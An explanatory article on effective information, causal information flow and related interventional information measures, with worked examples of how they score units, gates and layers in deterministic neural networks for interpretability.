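# Effective information, causal information flow and related measures as relevance scores for units in deterministic neural networks

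## Why causal relevance is hard to grade in a deterministic network

Effective information, causal information flow and related measures quantify, in bits, how strongly one part of a system influences another. They come from the study of complex systems, and some researchers have since used them to score the relevance of an artificial neural network's internal variables. Interest in such scores comes largely from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a trained network computes its answers. A large network has so many internal variables that a usable explanation must focus on the ones that matter.

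Causally relevant units are hard to pick out because a trained network is usually deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output by the same route. Most statistical methods for grading a cause need it to vary somewhat independently of everything around it, but in a deterministic network the input fixes every unit's activation.

### Networks, units and interventions

A feedforward network is a chain of functions. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small one as

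H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

where X is the input, Y is the output, and H₁ and H₂ are lists of numbers known as hidden layers. Each function typically takes weighted sums of the numbers in the layer before, adds a constant to each sum, and passes the result through a fixed curve, the activation function. Two common curves are tanh, which flattens out at −1 and +1, and ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Training sets the weights, and after that they stay put. A unit is any internal variable of such a network. It may be one neuron's activation (a single entry of H₁, say) or one feature direction, a weighted combination of many activations that researchers treat as a single quantity.

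The network computes every number from earlier ones, so its wiring diagram is also a causal diagram. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a paper on self-repair in language models, states that "the compute graph is the causal graph".

Intervening on a unit means overwriting its value partway through the computation and letting everything downstream run as usual. Judea Pearl's notation for this is do(X = x). *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example with a tiny network. On the input [0, 1], the network has hidden values h₁ = −0.34 and h₂ = 0.94 and an output of −1.2, which counts as "false". Overwriting h₁ with 1.34 while keeping the same input changes the output to 0.48, which counts as "true".

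Observing a unit's value gives information about the input, and about every other unit that shares the input, because the value depends on its causes. Setting the unit to a value breaks that dependence, so the value gives no such information. The joint distribution of a causal system is a product with one factor per variable, each giving the probability of that variable given its direct causes. In *Quantifying Causal Influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013), the do-operator removes the factor for the variable being set, puts the chosen constant in its place, and leaves the other factors unchanged.

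### Entropy and its relatives

The entropy of a variable Z measures the uncertainty about its value:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits. The conditional entropy H(Z|X) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains after learning X.

Mutual information is the difference between the two:

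I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X)

If X is a fair bit and Z is a copy of it that is wrong one time in ten, their mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A perfect copy would give 1 bit.

Conditional mutual information is what X adds for someone who already knows a further variable W:

I(X;Z|W) = H(Z|W) − H(Z|X,W)

Let X and W be independent fair bits, and let Z be their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. X alone gives 0 bits of information about Z, but it gives 1 bit to someone who already knows W.

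The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a distribution p departs from another distribution q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(z) log₂ [p(z)/q(z)]

The divergence between two distributions depends on their order, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. For a coin that lands heads three times in four, the divergence from a fair coin is 0.19 bits, compared with 0.21 bits in the other direction. Mutual information is the divergence of the joint distribution p(x,z) from the product p(x)p(z), which is what the joint distribution would be if X and Z were independent.

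Mutual information is also symmetric, so I(X;Z) always equals I(Z;X). *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2020) calls this the symmetry puzzle, because a causal channel from X to Z carries no information from Z to X. This suggests that such quantities cannot measure causation on their own.

### What observation misses

If the input is fixed, every unit in a deterministic network has exactly one value, and every defined conditional probability is 0 or 1. On a familiar account of causation, a cause raises the probability of its effect. Testing this for a unit means comparing the probability of the output given the unit's actual value, which is 1, with its probability given some other value on the same input. The unit never takes another value on that input, so the second probability is undefined (zero divided by zero). Mutual information doesn't distinguish the units either, because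 the input X determines the output Y. This makes H(Y|X) = 0, so I(U;Y|X) = 0 for every unit U in every deterministic network.

Interventions avoid the division by zero. Ay and Polani (2006) point out in *Information Flows in Causal Networks* that interventional probabilities come from the mechanisms, not from observed frequencies, so they are defined even for combinations of values that never occur.

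Letting the input vary only partly solves the problem. In one of Ay and Polani's examples, relettered here, two units, A and B, both copy a fair coin S, and an output Z copies A. The conditional mutual information I(A;Z|B) is 0, because knowing B is enough to predict Z. Yet Z gets its value only from A, so overwriting A changes Z, while overwriting B has no effect.

This is the limit of a gradual effect, which Ay works out for a similar case. If the bystander B agrees with A 90% of the time, the conditional mutual information between the true cause A and the output Z, given B, is 0.47 bits. At 99% agreement it is 0.08 bits, and at perfect agreement it is zero. Over the same range, B's ordinary mutual information with Z rises to one bit. At perfect agreement, the observations would be the same if Z copied B instead of A, so no statistic computed from them could distinguish the two cases.

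Unconditioned mutual information between a unit and the output can be high when the unit has no influence and zero when it does. Janzing and colleagues note that two variables with a common cause can share information with no arrow between them, and in a network the input is a common cause of nearly everything. A unit whose outgoing weights are all zero can therefore still correlate strongly with the output. In a version of Ay and Polani's example, A and B both copy the same coin flip, and Z is their XOR. Because A and B always agree, Z is always 0 and shares no information with either of them. But if an intervention holds B fixed, Z is completely determined by the coin. Mutual information would likewise miss the influence of two pathways in a network that cancelled on every ordinary input.

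### The information-plane dispute

Another difficulty is that activations are effectively real numbers. Deep-learning researchers ran into this in a debate that began with *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017). Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked each layer's mutual information with the input and with the correct label during training. They used small tanh networks and 4,096 equally likely inputs, and sorted each activation into one of 30 equal bins. The layers first gained information about the label and then, over a much longer phase, lost information about the input. They believed this compression was largely responsible for the networks' success on new data.

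Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, objected that the mutual information being plotted was infinite. Without noise, a continuous activation preserves its input, and the estimate is finite only because the activations are binned. The bins are not part of the network, and Saxe and colleagues call the choice "somewhat arbitrary". They attributed the compression to the tanh activation function. As the weights of a tanh network grow, its activations concentrate in the two end bins, until a neuron holds about one bit of information. ReLU activations have no upper limit to concentrate at, and the ReLU networks in their experiments showed no compression phase.

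Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that the mutual information between the input and a hidden layer is infinite for continuous inputs, almost all weights, and activation functions such as tanh. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) shows that plain ReLU can give finite values. With a finite list of inputs, the true value is finite but useless. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, show that for tanh-like activation functions it equals the entropy of the input, which for 4,096 equally likely inputs is 12 bits both before and after training. When they shrank the bins used to estimate the information, the measured curves converged on that constant. The changes measured with larger bins reflected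 the clustering of similar inputs, which is a geometric effect and not a loss of information.

Later work mostly confirmed that the results depend heavily on the choice of bins. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported that bins of fixed width understate compression in ReLU networks. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, surveyed twenty studies with conflicting results and found the case against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the case for one. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, in *Information Bottleneck* (2021), could support or refute the original claims by changing the binning. The cleanest recent test uses no bins for the hidden layers. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, trained 375 networks whose activations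 are always 0 or 1. Late compression was common, but it had no consistent relation to performance on new data.

For anyone who wants to rank units, the awkward part is the constant. Lorenzen and colleagues observe that at infinite precision, with invertible activation functions and randomly initialised weights, a neuron takes a different value on every input in the dataset. Each such neuron therefore identifies the input completely, and has the same mutual information with the output as every other. The scores tie again, this time at the maximum. (Infinite values can return under intervention as well, so some limit on precision is unavoidable.)

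### Whether a unit matters, and how much

Even in a deterministic network, whether a unit makes any difference to the output has a definite answer, which can be found by changing the unit while holding everything else fixed and checking whether the output changes. Unfortunately, it almost always does. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) makes this point for ordinary layered networks, where intervening on a neuron reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream, so the experiment only recovers the wiring diagram the engineer already had.

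The function a network computes does not determine how much difference a unit makes, because it gives the output for each value the unit could take but contains no weights for those values. Suppose a unit can take the values 0 to 3, is currently at 0, and changes the output only if it reaches 3. If all three alternatives count equally, one change in three has an effect. If the unit never reaches 3 on real data, one could equally say that it has no influence.

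A relevance score also has to weight the possible contexts, meaning the values of all the other inputs and units. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, so changing one input has an effect only when the other is 1. How often the other input is 1 depends on what feeds the gate.

The form of the average also matters. The simplest grade in use, the average causal effect of a binary variable X on a binary variable Y, is P(Y=1|do(X=1)) − P(Y=1|do(X=0)). For an AND gate whose other input is 1 half the time, it is 0.5, which seems fair. For an XOR gate under the same condition, it is 0, even though flipping X always flips the output, because half the flips raise Y, half lower it, and the two effects cancel in the average. Janzing and colleagues reject the measure for this reason. It also compares only two settings of the cause, whereas a neuron has many, so one would have to justify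 the choice of two. Mutual information avoids both problems when applied to imposed values within a given context, because it registers any dependence, in any direction, across all the values used.

A relevance score requires a choice of how to weight inputs and interventions. Asiaee proposes that interpretability experiments state these weights openly, so that every score is an average over a declared distribution of inputs and a declared distribution of interventions. In one common test, the experimenter swaps each chosen internal variable, with probability p, for its value from a run on a different input. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the test much more severe, and Asiaee treats the new result as evidence for a different claim rather than as a better or worse estimate of the same one.

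### Bringing the randomness in from outside

If grading requires variation that the network lacks, the experimenter can add it. Ay and Polani compare this to tracing water through a river system with a dye that the river does not naturally contain. Wherever the dye turns up, water must have flowed from the point where it was added. In an information-processing system, the dye is noise that is unrelated to anything else in the system, so any mutual information between the noise and a later variable must have flowed there from the noise. They warn that the analogy is imperfect because information flows, unlike water flows, are not additive. A trace of dye reveals the river's undisturbed current, but a small disturbance may not reveal the information flow in the undisturbed system.

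Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also acknowledged that mutual information cannot distinguish a simple deterministic function from a very complicated one, and proposed adding a little randomness to fix this. Their noise blurs fine distinctions, whereas the river version measures the randomness itself and gives a high score to a network that passes it on perfectly.

Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, express the idea with the do-operator. They draw the imposed values from a probability distribution, rather than making a single intervention do(X = x), and measure how many bits of the imposed randomness reach the next layer. The imposed values are independent of the unit's ordinary causes, so any information that arrives downstream must have started with the intervention. Mattsson and colleagues use the maximum-entropy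 distribution, which makes every state equally likely when the set of states is finite. Ay and Polani's measure instead uses the distribution that the unit already has in the running system.

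## Setting a unit at random and measuring what gets through

Effective information and causal information flow are both cases of one formula. Let X be the unit, Y the later variable chosen as the effect, and q the intervention distribution. The interventional mutual information from X to Y is

I_q(X→Y) = Σₓ Σ_y q(x) P(y|do(x)) log₂ [ P(y|do(x)) / Σₓ′ q(x′) P(y|do(x′)) ]

Here q(x) is the probability that the experimenter imposes the value x, and P(y|do(x)) is the probability that Y then equals y. The denominator is the overall probability of y across all imposed values. *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* (Hoel, 2017) calls the distribution of these overall probabilities the effect distribution. The logarithm is positive when imposing x makes y more likely than it is overall. For a single x, summing over y gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence of that value's effects from the effect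 distribution, and the formula averages these divergences using the weights q(x).

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2020) marks interventions with a hat over the variable and points out that deleting the hats turns causal information flow back into ordinary mutual information. Janzing and colleagues read the same expression as a communication channel, a table listing the probability of each output for each input. The inputs are the imposed values and the outputs are their effects. Hoel stresses that the table is fixed, but the amount of information sent changes with the distribution of inputs. The score therefore depends on both the table and q. Philosophers of science reached the same conclusion about "specificity", roughly the degree to which different values of a cause produce different effects. *Measuring Causal Specificity* (Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues,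 2015) shows that specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause.

An equivalent form is easier to calculate with:

I_q(X→Y) = H_q(Y) − Σₓ q(x) H(Y|do(x))

The first term is the entropy of the effect distribution, and the second is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after an intervention. In one of Ay and Polani's examples, imposing 0 on a binary unit always produces the output 0, while imposing 1 produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the experimenter imposes each value half the time, the output is 0 three-quarters of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. The remaining uncertainty is 0 bits after imposing 0 and 1 bit after imposing 1, which averages 0.5 bits, so the score is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits.

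### The deterministic case

Suppose the network is deterministic and the context stays fixed. Y is then a function of X alone, Y = f(X), and P(y|do(x)) is 1 if y = f(x) and 0 otherwise. No uncertainty remains after an intervention, so the second term vanishes:

I_q(X→Y) = H_q(f(X))

The score is the entropy of the output when X follows q. The network adds no randomness of its own, and it loses information about the experimenter's random choice of X only by sending different states of X to the same output.

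The function f therefore affects the score only through its partition of the states of X into non-overlapping groups, where two states are in the same group if they have the same effect. The score is −Σ_g Q(g) log₂ Q(g), where Q(g) is the total probability that q gives to the states in group g.

For example, suppose a ReLU unit computes the effect Y = ReLU(X + C − 2), where X has the states 0, 1, 2 and 3, and C is another input that is either 0 or 1.

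| Imposed value of X | Y when C = 0 | Y when C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |

With C held at 0, the partition is {0, 1, 2} and {3}. If q is uniform, the groups have weights 3/4 and 1/4. In the original formula, states 0, 1 and 2 each have a divergence of log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits, and state 3 has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The average over the four states is 0.81 bits, which is also the entropy of a variable with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. Hoel gets the same number for a deterministic four-state system in which three states lead to one successor, and calls this kind of loss degeneracy. If each state had its own effect, the full 2 bits would get through.

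If q gives 0.7 to state 0 and 0.1 to each of the others, the partition is the same, but its weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score falls to 0.47 bits. If q gives state 3 probability 0, the score is 0. With C held at 1, the partition becomes {0, 1}, {2} and {3}, and the score under a uniform q is 1.5 bits.

Two upper limits on the score follow from the partition. The first is the entropy of q, which the score reaches only if every state with nonzero probability under q has a different effect. The score reaches this limit in Ay and Polani's copying example, because a perfect copy passes on the full entropy of its source. Schamberg and colleagues illustrate the limit with a lottery. Winning has a large effect on a person's spending, but so few people win that the variable "won or lost" has almost no entropy, and the measured effect is close to zero. With odds of one in a million, it could not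 exceed about 0.00002 bits. The second limit is log₂ k, where k is the number of groups. A distribution that gives every group the same weight reaches it, so log₂ k is the channel capacity of a deterministic unit in a fixed context.

The partition groups a unit's states by whether they produce the same output and ignores how far apart the outputs are, so a score in bits is a poor guide to whether an effect is large enough to matter. Under a uniform q, a unit whose four states produce the outputs 0, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 scores 2 bits, and so does a unit whose states produce 0, 10, 20 and 30. Schamberg and colleagues describe this as a general difference between information measures and the average causal effect, which is measured in the units of the outcome (dollars, in the lottery example).

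Reading a score as a sum of contributions from individual values is also risky. The divergences above suggest that state 3 is nearly five times as informative as state 2. But the second form of the formula would assign every state the same 0.81 bits, because the output's entropy drops from 0.81 bits to 0 whichever value the experimenter imposes. Schamberg and colleagues note that, in general, mutual information does not imply any particular measure for a single value.

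### When the other inputs vary

In the ReLU example, let C be a fair coin that is independent of the imposed value. Imposing 2 on X now produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The unit computes the same function as before, but the variation in C makes it look like a noisy channel to anyone who sees only X and Y.

Under a uniform q, the outputs 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 5/8, 1/4 and 1/8, with an entropy of 1.30 bits. Setting the unit to 0 or 1 leaves no uncertainty about the output, and setting it to 2 or 3 leaves 1 bit, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits. The score is the difference, 0.80 bits, which is lower than the score in either context alone (0.81 and 1.5 bits).

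Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023), in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, give a similar example about an ice-cream shop. Sales are the sum of two binary variables, advertising and warm weather. The weather is warm half the time, and the shop advertises one day in four. Fixing the advertising leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about sales, all due to the weather, and the measured influence of advertising is 0.41 bits. If the weather is also fixed, advertising determines sales completely, and its measured influence is 0.81 bits.

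Their measure, causal information gain, differs from I_q only in that it subtracts the remaining uncertainty from the entropy of Y in the undisturbed system, rather than from its entropy under the interventions. Simoes and colleagues note that in the ice-cream example every choice of q gives the same 0.41 bits. This includes a policy of advertising every day, for which I_q is 0 because nothing varies. Causal information gain measures how much an intervention reduces uncertainty about the outcome, which is useful in the shop example. It can't grade units on a fixed input to a deterministic network, because there is no uncertainty to reduce and every unit gets 0.

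So there are two ways to handle a varying context, and they give different numbers. One is to average over contexts before computing the information. If r(c) is the probability of context c, this means using

P(y|do(x)) = Σ_c r(c) P(y|do(x), c)

in the formula, which gives 0.80 bits for the ReLU unit. The other is to compute the information separately in each context and then average the results:

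Σ_c r(c) I_q(X→Y | c)

For the same unit this is the average of 0.81 and 1.5, or 1.16 bits. Ay and Polani define both kinds. Their basic information flow averages out whatever the experimenter does not control, whereas the flow "imposing" other variables comes from fixing those variables, computing the flow for each setting, and taking the mean. (In their version, the distribution of X may also change from one setting to another.)

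If q is the same in every context, averaging afterwards gives a figure at least as high as averaging first. The gap is the conditional mutual information I(X;C|Y), which here is 0.36 bits. This is how much more someone who sees the output would learn about the imposed value if they also learned the context. For the XOR of two fair bits, averaging first gives 0 bits and averaging afterwards gives 1 bit.

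A researcher running a network knows which input went in, so there is usually little reason to treat variation between inputs as noise. Averaging first could also hide the effect of almost any single unit, because the network's output depends heavily on its input. The averaged figure is still useful for showing whether a unit's effect is recognisable without knowing the input. A unit that always pushes the network towards the same answer can score well, while one whose effect reverses from input to input may score zero.

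The same ambiguity appears in work on trained networks. Mattsson and colleagues score the connection between a neuron and a neuron in the next layer in two ways. To compute what they call sensitivity, they randomise the first neuron in isolation from the rest of the network. To compute EI_parts, they randomise the whole layer at once and measure the same pair, so the other neurons act as noise. The two scores can differ a great deal. If a neuron adds two fair bits, each bit scores 1 when randomised alone but 0.5 when the other is also random. The individual scores therefore add up to 2 in the first case and 1 in the second, while the two bits treated as a single joint cause score 1.5.

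### What remains to be chosen

Before the formula gives a number, the experimenter has to settle four things: the intervention distribution, the context, the resolution and the effect variable.

The choice of q is the most visible, because q appears in the formula and supplies all the weights. Effective information and causal information flow differ in this choice.

The context also includes how the experimenter treats any units between X and Y, which can be left to respond to the intervention or held fixed. In one of Ay and Polani's examples, a source sends one bit directly to the output and a second bit through an intermediate node. If the two bits are independent and fair, the flow from source to output is 2 bits (the total effect) when the intermediate node responds and 1 bit (the direct effect) when the experimenter fixes it. Hoel treats such decisions as part of building a causal model,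 in which background elements may be frozen in one state or left to vary with the interventions.

Resolution determines which outputs count as the same, and therefore how the partition groups a unit's states. Chvykov and Hoel (2020), in *Causal Geometry*, keep the score finite for a continuous dimmer switch by adding one error to the switch setting and another to the measured brightness of the bulb. Even with finitely many states, very fine resolution makes the score uninformative. If every state of a unit produces a slightly different output, each state forms its own group, and the score equals the entropy of q whatever function the network computes. Units with the same q then tie, much as they did under observation.

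Finally, the effect variable could be the next layer, the logits (the raw scores from which a classifier picks its answer) or the final decision. In the ReLU example with C held at 1 and q uniform, the input to the ReLU is different for each state of X, so it carries all 2 bits. After the ReLU, 1.5 bits are left. If the network's decision depends only on whether Y is above 0, the states form two equal groups and the score is 1 bit. If the decision changes only when Y is above 2, none of the four states can change it, and the score is 0. In a fixed context, the score cannot rise from one variable to a later one if all of X's influence on the later variable passes through the earlier one, because states of X that produce the same earlier value also produce the same later value. Many units therefore tend to get the maximum score when the effect variable is close to them, and most may get zero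 when it is the final decision.

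## Effective information: the maximum-entropy choice

Effective information (EI) fixes the intervention distribution as uniform, so every state of the cause has the same probability. This choice is called "maximum-entropy" because the uniform distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution over n states, log₂ n bits. If the cause consists of several units, a uniform distribution over their joint states is equivalent to setting each unit uniformly at random, independently of the others.

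Effective information (EI) comes from theoretical neuroscience. In *Measuring information integration*, Tononi and Sporns (2003) wanted to measure how well a network such as the brain integrates information, and needed a quantity that covered every possible causal interaction between two of its parts. To find the EI from part A to part B, they inject maximum-entropy noise into A's outgoing connections and measure the entropy of B's resulting states. A may affect B directly or through the rest of the system. B's entropy equals the EI if only A makes B vary, as in a deterministic network with everything else held fixed. Otherwise, one has to subtract the part of B's entropy that comes from other sources.

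Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, writes the result as a mutual information:

EI(A→B) = I(A; B), with independent noise sources in place of A's elements

EI is directional, unlike ordinary mutual information, because B does not affect the noise sources. If B copies a binary A and no connection leads back, EI is 1 bit from A to B and 0 bits from B to A. EI also covers all the effects A could have, including those that never occur when the system runs undisturbed. It cannot exceed the smaller of the maximum entropies of A and B. Tononi later used EI in a theory of consciousness, but the definition doesn't depend on that theory.

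Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, turned EI into a general measure of causation and used it to compare fine and coarse descriptions of the same system. In their version, the cause is the state of a whole system at one moment, and the effect is its state one step later. In 2017, Hoel restated EI as the mutual information between a distribution of interventions and the distribution of their effects, which is I_q with a uniform q. He sometimes uses the name more loosely, for any mutual information between interventions and effects, because EI predates causal information flow and similar measures. But he treats the uniform distribution as the standard case, and without it EI would not be a separate measure.

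### Determinism and degeneracy

For a cause with n possible states, q(x) is 1/n for every x, and the entropy form of the score becomes

EI = H(Y) − (1/n) Σₓ H(Y|do(x))

where H(Y) is the entropy of the effect distribution under uniform interventions. EI can fall short of its maximum, log₂ n, for two reasons. Noise may make the outcome of an intervention uncertain, or different interventions may lead to the same outcome. Hoel gives each kind of loss its own coefficient. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, write the coefficients in terms of entropies, which for a uniform distribution gives

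determinism = 1 − [(1/n) Σₓ H(Y|do(x))] / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(Y) / log₂ n

Subtracting one from the other and multiplying by log₂ n recovers the original score:

EI = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy)

Hoel's 2017 formulas use Kullback-Leibler divergences from the uniform distribution. They give the same coefficients because the divergence of any distribution p from the uniform distribution over n states is log₂ n − H(p). *Emergence as the conversion of information* leaves both terms in bits instead of dividing them by log₂ n.

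Determinism is 1 if every intervention has a certain outcome, and 0 if every outcome is completely random. Degeneracy is 0 if the effects, taken together, are spread evenly over the n states, and 1 if every intervention leads to the same state. One of Hoel's examples has four states. States 1 and 2 each lead to state 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, while states 3 and 4 always lead to state 4. The uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits after half of the interventions and 0 after the other half, which averages 0.79 bits. The effect distribution gives 1/6 to each of the first three states and 1/2 to the fourth, so its entropy is 1.79 bits. Determinism is therefore 0.60, degeneracy is 0.10, and EI is log₂ 4 × (0.60 − 0.10) = 1 bit.

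A system can also have an EI of 0 in two opposite ways. Both coefficients are 0 if every state leads to a completely random state, and both are 1 if every state leads to the same state. EI is 0 in either case because the state the experimenter imposes doesn't affect what happens next.

The factor log₂ n gives larger sets of states more weight. Hoel compares a light switch with a dial that has 256 settings, each with its own brightness. Both are fully deterministic and have no degeneracy, but the switch has an EI of 1 bit and the dial has 8. According to the survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, researchers often divide EI by log₂ n to compare systems of different sizes. If all the units in a network have the same number of states, this division does not change their ranking.

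In a deterministic system with a fixed context, determinism is 1 and EI is again just the entropy of the output:

EI = log₂ n × (1 − degeneracy) = H(Y)

With a uniform distribution, this is just a matter of counting. Let k(x) be the number of states that have the same effect as x, including x itself. Then

EI = (1/n) Σₓ log₂ [n / k(x)]

A state adds log₂ n to the sum if no other state has the same effect, and nothing if all n states have the same effect. EI therefore depends only on how many states share each effect.

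Comolatti and Hoel connect the coefficients to two older ideas about causation. Determinism generalises sufficiency, and degeneracy is an inverse form of necessity. A cause is sufficient for an effect to the degree that the effect follows it, and necessary to the degree that the effect fails to occur when a different cause takes its place. For an AND gate, the input (0, 0) is fully sufficient for the output 0. But two of the other three inputs also produce 0, so if those three are equally likely, the necessity of (0, 0) is 1/3.

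Comolatti and Hoel point out that necessity has no value without a distribution over the alternative causes. In a trained network with a fixed context, every state of a unit is fully sufficient for its effect, and the determinism coefficient is 1 under any intervention distribution. Units therefore differ only in the degeneracy term, which changes with the distribution. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) acknowledges that some researchers have criticised EI's uniform distribution. His newer theory works directly with sufficiency, necessity and their generalisations, but still weights all states equally.

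### What EI gives for simple gates

Logic gates are small enough to work out by hand, and they show how the score for a group of units differs from the scores of its members. Let A and B be binary inputs. Under a uniform distribution over their four joint states, A and B are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

An AND gate maps three of its four joint input states to 0 and one to 1. This is the same three-to-one split as in the ReLU unit with C held at 0, so the joint EI of the inputs is again 0.811 bits. An XOR gate maps two states to each output, which gives log₂(4/2) = 1 bit. If one output copies A and another copies B, each joint state has its own effect and the joint EI reaches its maximum of 2 bits.

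The degeneracy coefficients are 0.594 for AND, 0.5 for XOR and 0 for the copies. The value for XOR is a little misleading. A binary output can carry at most 1 bit, so 0.5 is the lowest degeneracy possible for a gate with four input states and one binary output. The coefficient makes most sense when causes and effects have the same number of states, as when a system moves from one of its own states to another.

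To score A alone, one can randomise both inputs and measure only the mutual information between A and the output. In the AND gate, the output is always 0 when A is 0 and equally likely to be 0 or 1 when A is 1. This matches the binary unit in Ay and Polani's example, so A scores 0.311 bits. In the XOR gate, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of A, so A scores 0.

Holding B fixed gives different numbers. A fully determines the AND gate's output when B is 1 and has no effect when B is 0, for an average of 0.5 bits. A fully determines the XOR gate's output in both cases, which gives 1 bit.

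| System | Joint EI of A and B | A alone, B random | A alone, B fixed (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.5 |
| XOR | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two copies | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In each row, the joint EI is the sum of the two numbers to its right, because when the inputs are independent, their joint information about the output is the information from one input alone plus what the other adds once the first is known. The joint score therefore has no natural division between the inputs, since the split depends on which input comes first. In an XOR gate, the first input gets 0 bits and the second gets 1, even though swapping them doesn't change the output.

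Scoring both inputs in the same way and adding the results also fails to give the joint EI. For XOR, the two scores add up to 0 bits if the other input is random and 2 bits if it is fixed, but the joint EI is 1 bit. The sum is correct only for the copies, because their inputs never interact. Tononi describes a much larger case, a camera sensor with a million independent photodiodes. Its joint states represent a million bits, but cutting the sensor into separate photodiodes would not change the camera's performance.

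### Extending EI to network layers

Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, adapted EI to artificial networks. They wanted to follow how whole layers change during training and what this might reveal about performance on new data, so they did not design their measures to rank neurons. They divide each neuron's range of activation into equal bins, which gives it a finite number of states. They then set all the neurons in a layer L₁ to independent random values at the same time, and observe the next layer, L₂. The EI of the layer is

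EI = I(L₁; L₂) under do(L₁ = maximum entropy)

where L₁ and L₂ stand for the joint states of all their neurons. This corresponds to the joint score for the gates. (Binning can bring back some apparent noise, because two activations in the same bin may have effects in different bins.)

The number of joint states grows very quickly with the number of neurons. With 8 bins each, six neurons have 262,144 joint states and 25 neurons have about 4 × 10²². For a handwritten-digit task, Marrow and colleagues shrank the images from 28 × 28 pixels to 5 × 5 and removed half of the digits to make the calculation feasible. They used ten million random samples and report that this was enough for their networks. The convergence tests in the preprint's supplement support this for layers of up to six neurons with 8 bins each. But the digit network has 25 inputs, and Marrow and colleagues warn that wider layers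 may need many more samples. Computing layer EI by direct sampling is infeasible for a network with thousands of neurons in each layer.

The two pairwise scores from the previous section, sensitivity (one neuron random at a time) and EI_parts (the whole layer random at once), become layer measures when added up over every neuron i in L₁ and j in L₂:

Sensitivity = Σᵢⱼ I(i; j) under do(i = maximum entropy)

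EI_parts = Σᵢⱼ I(i; j) under do(L₁ = maximum entropy)

Sensitivity replaces determinism, which would be uninformative in a deterministic network. Degeneracy is then sensitivity minus EI, and represents the information lost because connections overlap.

Marrow and colleagues call the difference between EI and EI_parts feedforward integrated information and use it to estimate how much of a layer's influence is joint. As one would hope, it is 0.189 bits for the AND gate, 1 bit for XOR and 0 for the copies.

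These quantities are harder to interpret when one neuron feeds several others. Suppose a single binary neuron has two exact copies in the next layer. Its two states have different effects, so EI is 1 bit and Hoel's degeneracy coefficient is 0. But sensitivity includes the same bit once for each copy, for a total of 2 bits, which makes the layer's degeneracy 1 bit. EI_parts is also 2 bits, so the integrated information is −1 bit. Marrow and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that a layer's joint effects are mostly noisy. This example has no noise and only one cause, and the negative value comes entirely from double counting.

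Degeneracy in the layer version can be negative too. A ReLU neuron that computes ReLU(A + B − 1) acts as an AND gate on binary inputs. Taking A's connection in isolation amounts to setting B to 0, which leaves ReLU(A − 1), and this is 0 whether A is 0 or 1. The same holds for B, so both connections have zero sensitivity. The joint EI is 0.811 bits, so the degeneracy is −0.811 bits. Marrow and colleagues trained their networks without added constants such as the −1 here, which rules out this construction, but most networks have them.

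### Scores for a single unit

Layer EI does not show which neuron is responsible for the information that gets through. Degeneracy and feedforward integrated information have the same limitation, because both are differences involving the layer total. Sensitivity and EI_parts are sums over pairs, so one could score a neuron by keeping only the terms for its own outgoing connections.

A score based on sensitivity measures an input's effect when all the other inputs are 0, which may never occur in practice. It would give each input of the ReLU version of AND a score of 0, although each fully determines the output when the other is 1. It could also give a high score to a neuron whose effect disappears under ordinary conditions, for example because other inputs keep the next neuron at the flat end of its tanh curve.

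EI_parts replaces that single context with random ones. This gives an AND input a nonzero score, but it scores an XOR input 0, because the direction of that input's effect depends entirely on the other input. This cannot happen between a neuron and a single tanh or ReLU neuron that it feeds directly. These activation functions never decrease, so raising one input can only raise the neuron's output or only lower it, depending on the sign of the weight. Across two or more layers, a network can compute XOR, so a unit that affects the output on every input can still score 0.

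Even between neighbouring layers, the scores shrink as layers get wider. If a neuron adds up 100 independent fair bits, each bit scores 1 when randomised alone but only about 0.007 when the other 99 are also random. Changing the bit still always changes the sum, but the score drops because it is hard to recognise one bit's contribution to the total without knowing the others.

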